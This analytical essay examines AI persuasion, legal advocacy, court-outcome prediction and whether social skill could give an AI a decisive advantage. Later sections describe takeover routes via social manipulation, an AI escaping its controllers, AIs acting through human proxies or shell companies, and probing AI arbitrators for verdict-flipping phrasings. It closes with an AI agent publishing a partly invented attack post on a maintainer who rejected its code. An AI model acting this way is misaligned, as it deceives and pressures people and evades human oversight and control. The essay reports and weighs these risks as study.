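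Other results were more encouraging. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while promotion had little effect on them, which matters because a false belief does less harm to others when people keep it to themselves.

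### Outside the laboratory

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most held a long conversation about an issue they might otherwise have ignored. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and people in the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

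Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

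The stealth effect may be small because people rarely mentioned the policy, which would have given the chatbot few chances to argue. Kalla's conclusion would still hold for chatbots that wait for a subject to come up. But an effect of 1 point is not trivial if the company behind a popular chatbot could produce it in millions of users. Most political adverts probably have a much smaller effect in real campaigns.

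Conversations about candidates also have smaller effects than conversations about policies. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is around four times the average effect of adverts tested in earlier elections, though an advert usually lasts less than a minute. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

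Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the adverts had won over many voters late in the campaign, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

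That is weak evidence about persuasive AI. Adverts are one-way messages, and in the 2025 experiments AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. Republicans also had an unpopular war and rising prices to explain, and nobody knows how they would have done without the adverts. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, quotes a Harvard report from late October that found no standout case of deepfakes misleading a particular group of voters, as many people had feared.

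Text messaging is a better test, because it uses the same medium as the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, who disliked AI but used chatbots to text voters. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than volunteers could. But Tadepalli quotes figures from one campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

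A small sum shows how much the reply rate matters. If a share *c* of the people a campaign contacts have a full conversation, and each conversation moves opinion by *e* points, the average shift is

*c* × *e*.

If everyone who replied had a conversation as effective as those in the experiments, with *c* at 1.7% and *e* at 12.9, the shift would be 0.22 points. A champion debater, with an effect of 8.3 points, would produce a shift of 0.14 points, so the AI's greater skill would add less than a tenth of a point. If a fifth of the voters had talked to the AI, the shift would be about 2.6 points. The AI's more important advantage may be that it can text everybody, while no campaign could hire enough debaters to do that.

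Foreign influence operations have had little visible success. Tadepalli recounts that OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these are the operations that OpenAI caught, and a more convincing one might be harder to notice.

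There is hardly any direct evidence on whether covert AI accounts change minds. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied the tactics of AI accounts that posed as ordinary Reddit users in a field experiment that its researchers abandoned. Analyzing tactics can't show whether the accounts changed readers' beliefs.

### Why the results differ so much

Tadepalli thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention. In experiments, people volunteer to read long messages and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from closing the door. Tadepalli also suspects that anyone willing to discuss a policy with a stranger for 15 minutes doesn't feel strongly about it. Simon argues that real influence may be much harder to achieve than persuasion in a study (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026). Forethought, a research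 organisation, thinks AI's broad persuasive ability is lower than its laboratory results suggest.

Other people think current tests understate what the models can do, and this view has some merit. In the 2026 experiments, each model worked from a single set of instructions and usually had one short conversation with a stranger. None had special training in persuasion, though the 2025 study found that such training can help. Developers have also released more capable models since the 2026 experiments. An AI that spent months learning what works on a particular person might do much better, although the person could also grow tired of it.

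Both views can be true, because better training would mostly raise *e*, while the field evidence is mostly about *c*. An AI that was unusually good at getting people to start a conversation and stay in it would change this assessment. None of these experiments tested that ability, because they paid people to take part. A campaign could test it fairly cheaply by sending voters different opening messages and counting the replies.

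Attention is less of a problem when the audience has to listen. Managers have to read a proposal before they approve it, and a negotiator can't ignore the other side's offer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a more worrying case, in which an AI tries to persuade its own auditors. The laboratory results may be a better guide to these settings than to elections. But auditors and negotiators usually know the subject better than survey participants do, and the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

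### Changing an opinion and changing the question

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the policy, candidate or conspiracy theory in advance, decided who would take part, and measured success by how far people's views on that question moved. An AI that does well in them would probably be good at convincing a neighbour that the quarry threatens the village's wells, but the studies can't show whether it would think to bring up the wells when everyone else was arguing about the road.

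A few details bear more closely on recasting. The debaters chose which proposals to argue for, which gave them modest control over the question, but the AI had no such choice and still won. In Chen and colleagues' study, conversations in which the AI offered concrete alternatives or compromises tended to move opinion more. A new alternative can change what people are choosing between, but this finding is also only a correlation. Moral reframing failed in the 2025 study, which is weak evidence that the AI's advantage doesn't come from skill at framing.

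A proper test would give people and AI models the losing side of the same dispute, with incomplete information about what the deciders want, and let them choose which issue to raise and whom to involve. A panel would then vote. Researchers would need to measure success by the vote rather than by changes in what the deciders value. Changing the county board's question from noise to water reversed the result, but the members would have given the same answers before and after if asked how much they valued jobs, quiet and safe water.

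## How well AI models do legal work and predict decision-makers

An advocate in court doesn't have to compete for attention the way a campaign does, because the judge has to consider what both sides file. Legal work is also largely reading and writing, and language models can learn from centuries of published rulings. So a lawsuit is one of the more promising places for AI to help a weaker party.

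### Answering legal questions

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues had 16 American law professors write 40 questions that a contracts student might ask after class. The professors wrote their own answers, then compared pairs of answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students. The AI did about as well as the best professor in the group.

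According to ThePrint, the models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a version that works from the course casebook. Google has since released stronger models. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* adds that the researchers matched the AI's answers to the length and structure of the human ones. Longer answers therefore can't explain this result, though they seem to explain much of the AI's win over the champion debaters. But the professors were explaining the law to students, with no opponent to answer and no judge to convince.

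### Following the law and persuading a judge

How much legal correctness helps an advocate depends on what judges respond to. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case, randomly varying whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the convictions of the more and less sympathetic defendants differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

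In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. As with law students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not. They tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like a human judge, and none worked.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran then used GPT-5 to repeat a second experiment, from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). The original experiment gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and asks which state has the most significant relationship to the case. Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the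 judges followed it in 52% of cases, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The judges may have been more careful than this suggests. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023) gives the experimenters' own summary, in which judges in the South Dakota version tended to apply the place-of-accident rule anyway. The judges also leaned towards plaintiffs, though not towards the more sympathetic party. Commenters on Hacker News quoted Posner and Saran's admission that a judge who departs from a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows. One commenter added that federal judges usually leave technical questions like this to their clerks.

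GPT-5's perfect score is very good news for a client who wants to know what the law requires, but less clearly so for one who needs to win, because an advocate has to persuade the judges who got 52%. In the war crimes case, a brief that concentrated on the precedent would have focused on a point that made no detectable difference. An advocate couldn't have discovered this from published opinions, because judges explain their decisions in terms of law. In a lecture covered by University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls this the "official story" of law, and he thinks AI models have learned it without the motives behind it.

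A model could still understand judges better than its decisions show when it is told to act as one. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested this more directly in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions by models, laypeople and legal professionals. Models told to follow the law mostly ignored fairness, and models told to be fair ignored the law, whereas people balanced the two. Models asked to predict what judges would decide were somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. This last result is probably the most relevant to advocacy, though the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old. A newer model that had read everything a particular judge had written might do much better.

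Doctrine matters even to a judge who decides on other grounds, because the judge has to write an opinion. If the judge in the quarry case feels sorry for the villagers, the missing groundwater study gives the judge a legal reason to rule for them. An AI could probably find and present that reason as well as most lawyers, but somebody still has to notice that the judge grew up on a farm with a well and may therefore sympathize with the villagers.

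### Lawyers on AI advocacy

Adam Unikowsky, who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, thinks AI would already be better at oral argument than most lawyers. In *Automating oral argument*, he describes giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued himself, and having it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He found its answers clear and responsive, and some made clever arguments he hadn't thought of. He says oral argument suits AI because lawyers have only two or three seconds to think before answering, and because they are supposed to stick to material already in the briefs, which leaves less room for invented cases.

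Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the result striking, but note that the audio version took substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Unikowsky also left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers. The justices had been responding to Unikowsky, so Claude never faced a follow-up to its own answers. The Court had also decided the case months before the test, so Claude may have seen the ruling. No judge scored the two performances.

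In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, by contrast, the appellate lawyer Moskovitz (2026) accepts that AI can write well-researched and logical briefs, but thinks experienced lawyers are better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating the human factors that influence judges. The experiments with judges give this view some support. However, one would expect an experienced appellate lawyer to say this, and the column doesn't test it.

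Unikowsky and Moskovitz could both be right, since they are mostly discussing different tasks. Unikowsky himself says that briefs usually matter more than oral argument. He also expects both sides to use AI eventually, which would make their advocates about equally good. A weaker party that had the worse lawyer would then catch up with its opponent but not get ahead.

### More people suing without lawyers

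People without a lawyer have the most to gain from AI that drafts legal documents. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented cases made up about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts for nearly twenty years, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their number rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, while the number filed by lawyers stayed about level. The increase was large in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is telling a story in the right format, and almost absent in areas that need sustained expertise, such as patents.

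Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that none of this proves AI caused the increase. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind on their debts often end up in court without a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also dropped many consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which left more people to sue for themselves. The response adds that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for the detector didn't cover legal text, and that such tools can wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language.

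The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers the concern about it. However, the sample included complaints written by lawyers, so the 18% isn't an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI. The other explanations are harder to rule out. Everyone got access to AI at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it, and Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect. The rise is steep enough that AI probably contributed to it, but how much is unknown.

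Self-represented plaintiffs have done about as well since AI arrived as they did before. Among their cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and the share won outright stayed below 1%. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in the complaints themselves, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that AI models overuse. The table compares complaints that scored high on these signs with others from the same period. It covers civil rights and some other cases under federal statutes, but excludes complaints written on a court's standard form.

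| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints look more professional but do worse. The difference in win rates could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, but the difference in dismissals probably isn't. AI didn't necessarily make the complaints worse. It may have let people with weaker claims file when they would otherwise have given up, and many of the plaintiffs were new to court. The outcome figures also exclude ongoing cases.

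A good lawyer might have advised some of these people not to sue. In the Philadelphia murder cases, the public defenders apparently helped their clients most by persuading them to plead guilty to lesser charges. A chatbot that drafts whatever its user asks for doesn't give that kind of advice.

### How volume becomes a burden

A lawsuit can cost an opponent a lot even if it fails, and AI could make this tactic much cheaper. Suppose the villagers pay a lawyer $2,000 to draft a motion, and the quarry company pays $1,500 to answer it. With $10,000, the villagers can file five motions, which cost the company $7,500. If AI cuts the price of drafting a motion to $50 and the company still pays $1,500 to answer each one, the villagers can file 200 motions for the same $10,000, which cost the company $300,000.

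No judge would put up with 200 motions. Courts can fine people who file abusively or make them ask permission before filing again, and the company can also use AI to write its answers. But a milder increase in filings does seem to be happening. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more documents and orders in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average for each court. Part of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases, but each case also generated 38% more documents and orders, compared with 23% more for cases with lawyers on both sides.

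Shah and Levy worry most about government agencies. People often sue agencies over civil rights, immigration and benefits, and agencies can't easily hire more lawyers. The courts can't expand quickly either, since only Congress can add federal judges. So far, cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic.

If delays come, they won't always favour the weaker side. They help the villagers only if the judge has stopped the digging. Large companies can also file in bulk. Georgetown Law's response mentions debt collectors that use AI to do this and win by default when the people they sue don't reply.

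Courts have responded mainly by trying to control the use of AI. They have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI made up. Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. In March 2025 a man representing himself in a New York appeals court tried to have an AI avatar present his argument, and the judges were displeased. Punishments and certification rules may reduce errors, but they do little to limit the number of filings. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to junior judges or a new lower court, or letting judges use more AI.

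### Predicting court rulings

A party that could predict rulings would know which cases to bring, which to settle and which argument to lead with. Published accuracy figures make prediction look easier than it is. *DRAssist* (2025), for example, cites an early program that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 75% accuracy. But that court finds a violation in most of the cases it decides, so a program could score well by predicting a violation every time.

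In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a much better model. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the same court and asked it to reason through each one and predict the ruling. Three law students rated the thoroughness of its reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Instructions to the model | Thoroughness of reasoning | Correct predictions |
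|---|---|---|
| No guidance on how to reason | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
| A method drawn from the court's own guide | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |
| Always predict a violation (no model) | | 17 of 22 |

Better reasoning didn't lead to better predictions, and GPT-5.4 beat the mindless strategy by at most one case. Twenty-two cases are too few to show that it has no skill at prediction, but it also had help that a real forecaster wouldn't have. It read the court's summary of the facts, written after hearing both sides, and a list of the precedents the court had cited.

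The way courts write up facts can reveal who won. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals. They identified 200 three-word phrases, such as "respondents failed to", that hint at the outcome. A simple program given only these phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the case summaries.

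When Watson and colleagues removed the phrases and retrained their model, it did almost as well as before. They conclude that the texts contain useful information besides the giveaways. That may be right, but it's hard to be sure they found all the giveaways. An AI chose the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with it only 53% of the time.

Using documents from before the ruling would avoid the problem, but researchers can rarely get them. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European court in which accuracy fell when the model had only such documents, although those documents may also have left out information that mattered. Tests on past cases can also go wrong if the model has access to later information. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a model asked to predict a disability benefits ruling as of June 2018 used a Supreme Court petition from October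 2018.

The villagers would need a forecast before they sue, when they have only some letters, a permit and a map of the wells. These studies provide little evidence of how accurate that forecast would be.

### Predicting events and publics

Researchers can test forecasts of world events more cleanly by asking about things that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which covers conflicts, economies and financial markets. It uses the Brier score, the average of

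(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025 the institute put the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, at 0.081. It expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. A weaker party could use forecasts like these to judge when an ally is likely to waver or a government to fall.

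Models can also predict how the public will respond to a message. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. GPT-4 was much less accurate in large studies that compared many similar treatments, so a campaign choosing between a dozen versions of an advert would probably still have to test them on real people.

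Evidence on whether AI models read legal language as people do is mixed. *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a Harvard Law School article, describes more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which led the researcher to conclude that the models don't interpret texts as people do. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), however, GPT-4.1's answers were about as close to a crowd's average answer as those of a typical crowd member, missing it by 19.7 points compared with 21 to 23.

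A more consistent problem is that models understate how much people differ. Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases, and their votes clustered more tightly than the 16 justices' votes. None of the models was at the conservative end of the range. These were the models' own votes rather than predictions, but an AI that wrote a brief it found convincing could misjudge what would persuade a conservative court.

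A model that predicts average opinion correctly can still misjudge how many people will act if it gets the spread of opinion wrong. Suppose support for the villagers averages 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 will sign their petition. If people's views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, about 40% will sign. A model that estimates the standard deviation at 5 would predict 16%, and might advise the villagers not to petition.

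### Why there is no simulator

The program that mastered Generals.io could play an enormous number of games against itself and learn from each result. An AI that wants to learn how to win lawsuits or recast disputes gets far fewer results, and gets them much more slowly. Suppose a new way of arguing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an advocate would need about

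7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

cases argued the old way and as many argued the new way. The US Supreme Court hears about 60 cases a year, so the test would take it about 52 years. Lower courts decide many more, but their cases differ so much that it's hard to tell what made the difference.

The audience would also change during those years. Judges who see hundreds of briefs with the same polished structure may start to discount them, and opponents will copy whatever works. Prediction also changes which cases reach a judge. If both the villagers and the company can see that the villagers will win, they will probably settle, and the judge will get only the cases that are hard to predict. A model could then be less accurate on this year's cases than on last year's without having become less capable.

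Scoring is difficult even with many examples. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that German examiners can differ by several points out of 18 on the same exam. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A lawsuit is even harder to grade. For example, the villagers could lose in court and still stop the quarry if the company's loan ran out during the case.

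AI graders would make it easier for an AI to practise legal arguments, but they seem to mark too generously. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI answers to a Polish legal exam much higher marks than the human examiners did, because it was too generous about their use of legal provisions and their logic. Raina and colleagues found that newer AI graders agreed with one another but only weakly with the law students in the study. Nyarko and colleagues had more success using a model to predict which answers professors would prefer. This may be because they used short answers on settled topics, where good answers are easier to recognise. An AI that practised long arguments with a flawed grader would learn to write whatever got high marks, even if the arguments were weak.

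Simulated judges have a similar weakness. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) describes the usual way to imitate a particular person, which is to write a short portrait from facts about them and ask the model how that person would answer. An advocate could try this with a judge or all nine members of the county board. But if the simulated people are more rigid and more alike than the real ones, practising on them could teach the wrong lessons. It might still catch an obvious blunder, such as arguing about noise to a board that worries about water.

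### Persuading an AI judge

The problem of finding a simulator largely disappears if the decider is itself an AI. Courts haven't handed their decisions to AI, but judges are beginning to use it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% said they used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% used AI for legal research. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, though the answer didn't decide the case. The American Arbitration Association has gone further and developed a platform for AI-driven arbitration, intended to settle private disputes faster and more cheaply.

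Other judges are uneasy about using AI. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI on an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's warning, taken from a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more, without always saying so.

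Some appeals that influence people would probably have little effect on an AI judge. If GPT-5 is representative, the villagers would gain little by describing the children who drink from the wells. But things that ought not to matter could affect an AI judge's decisions. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether to break a contract when doing so would be profitable. The share of answers in favour ranged from 3.9% to 100%, depending on the model. Adding a clause that set the damages in advance raised that share by 8.9 points on average, apparently because the clause reframed a promise as an option with a price, which affects people in much the same way.

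The differences between models also give an advantage to whoever chooses the arbitrator. A company that writes thousands of contracts could test several AI arbitrators on its typical disputes and use the small print to name the one that favours it most. Its customers would have no reason to check the choice until they had a dispute.

The wording of a legal question can also change a model's answer. *Generative Gap Filling* reanalyses an experiment that put five contested legal questions to GPT-4.1, each in 2,000 phrasings. For two questions, the verdict changed in at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the phrasings. For another it changed in 2% to 9%, and for the remaining two the verdicts split almost evenly.

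Even 3% would be a weakness if a party could practise on the same model. Suppose each new phrasing has an independent 3% chance of reversing the verdict. A party that tried 100 phrasings would have a

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one that worked, and it could do so in an afternoon for a few dollars. The real chance would be lower, because similar phrasings tend to get similar answers and the other side would also file a brief. The other side could search for a helpful phrasing as well.

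An arbitration service could make this much harder by keeping its exact model and instructions secret, or by rewording each submission several times and taking the most common verdict. It could also send a case to a human whenever the verdicts differed. People would then decide most contested cases, and an advocate would again have only one chance to persuade them.

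## Whether this skill would give an AI a decisive advantage

Winning a lawsuit, or changing a stranger's mind about a policy, is a long way from running the world. But some writers on AI think that enough social skill could help an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against everyone else combined. Applied to recasting, the argument needs five premises:

1. Recasting often settles contests between unequal parties.
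2. It depends mainly on command of language and on modelling other people.
3. AI will far exceed humans at both.
4. An AI with that lead will win real disputes.
5. Its victories will add up to lasting control.

If each of the five premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. AI could still gain power in other ways, for example by hacking or by doing most of the world's work.

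History only partly supports the first two premises. Mauritius used law and UN votes to get Britain to sign away the Chagos Islands, but lobbyists in Washington substantially reframed only a handful of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. Skill with words often seems to have mattered less than having legal standing or an ally with leverage. AI models beat champion debaters in text conversations mainly because they write so fast, and there is little evidence that they can predict what a particular judge or county board will do.

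*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes debating, building relationships, drawing attention to a topic and inventing ideologies. By that measure, Linch places current models between the median person and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty. A superhuman persuader would have to be clearly better than people like Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in conversation.

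### How persuasion could lead to power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wanted. Having one superpower could help an AI gain another. An AI that was good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked, and a persuasive one could presumably talk people into giving it money or computers.

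Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't need social skill alone to be enough for a decisive advantage. But progress in other fields doesn't guarantee that AI will acquire social skill. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom switches between two meanings of intelligence, the ability to do most human mental tasks and a quantity on a single scale. If intelligence is a single quantity, an AI far above humans at mathematics should be far above them at persuasion too. If it is a collection of skills, persuasion may need its own training, and an AI can't practise on millions of judges.

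*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, it is much less clear that the AI would try, since a failed attempt could get it shut down.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, describes an AI that has its own goals but is too weak to take over. He points out that its human controllers could modify it or shut it down at any time, which puts it in a desperate position. It might try to escape or seek legal and social freedom. Barnett thinks that even powerful AIs would have little reason to kill or steal, because they could get rich through lawful trade at much less risk. He objects far less to AIs gaining power this way than to a sudden or violent takeover.

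Barnett also doubts that any one AI would get far enough ahead of its competitors to take over alone. His argument therefore supports a large transfer of power to AIs as a group, but counts against one of them gaining a decisive advantage.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any AI seeking it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a police officer can refuse an order. Once AI does this work better or more cheaply, firms and governments that don't use it will fall behind those that do. Governments funded mainly by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. A government funded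 mainly by taxes on AI profits might become less responsive for the same reason.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to human labour, so a general strike would halt most of the economy. If machines did nine tenths of that work, a strike would withdraw labour worth only about 6% of GDP.

A government that ran on AI would need less cooperation from soldiers, taxpayers and officials, so people would have less leverage over it. This would hurt weaker parties in particular, because protesters could win the argument and still change nothing. People could lose influence this way even if no AI were good at recasting disputes.

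Kulveit and colleagues also think losses in one area would speed up losses in others. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that would protect them. Kulveit and colleagues offer some ways to slow the process, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Voters who lose their jobs may well try to interrupt it while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country that slows down risks falling behind its rivals. That problem is real but not insurmountable, since countries have agreed to limit other dangerous technologies.

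### Standing and personhood

The most obvious obstacle for an AI that wants to win disputes lawfully is that it can't be a party to them. It has no standing to sue, can't own anything and can't vote. Legal personhood, the capacity to bear legal rights and duties, would usually let it sue and own property, but not vote. Corporations already have a form of legal personhood, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains.

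Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood, declare that it can't be conscious, or do something related. Four of these bills had passed by mid-2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The article still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but the legislature had passed it in April. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

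Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that it then passed a Senate committee. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June.

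These laws take little away from AI today, since it isn't a legal person in the other states either. But they make it harder for an AI to win rights later, because its allies would first have to repeal laws that passed almost unanimously. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found near-identical wording in many of the bills and virtually no organised opposition to them, so the people who want to keep AI out of court have so far been much better organised than anyone who might want to let it in. A later legislature could still repeal the laws, especially if companies found they could make money from AI with legal rights.

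An AI without standing to sue can work through someone who has it. If it wanted to stop the quarry for reasons of its own, it could find a villager whose well was at risk, draft the complaint and suggest a lawyer. The case would look ordinary to the judge. A company would be even more useful than a villager, because it can own land, hire people and outlive its founders. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing company law might let software control a company with no human members.

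Ohio's bill is meant to block some of these arrangements. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* says the bill would stop AI from having legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner. But a human manager could still approve everything an AI recommended, and it is hard to see how any law could forbid people to take advice.

Relying on a proxy has risks, though. If the quarry company offers to pipe in clean water, the villager can take the offer and drop the case, whatever the AI wants. A company director can keep the money. The AI can't sue either of them for breaking an agreement, because it can't legally make one. It would have to keep its proxies loyal through persuasion, payment or threats, and the more important the dispute became, the more the AI's opponents could offer them to change sides.

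Scholars disagree about whether personhood would make AI safer. Some argue that AIs with rights like a corporation's would have more reason to trade and behave well. But personhood would let them accumulate resources legally and stop depending on a villager or a director who might desert them.

### The agent that accused a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent tried several kinds of recasting in one blog post. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An account called MJ Rathbun offered a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh identified the account as an AI agent's and rejected the change, because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

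The agent replied with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh reprints parts of it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent shifted the question from the project's rules to Shambaugh's motives, claiming that he felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It also appealed to a wider audience, and tried to hold him to his own standards by pointing out that he had submitted speed improvements himself. It summarized its case as "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent invented some of the details in the post.

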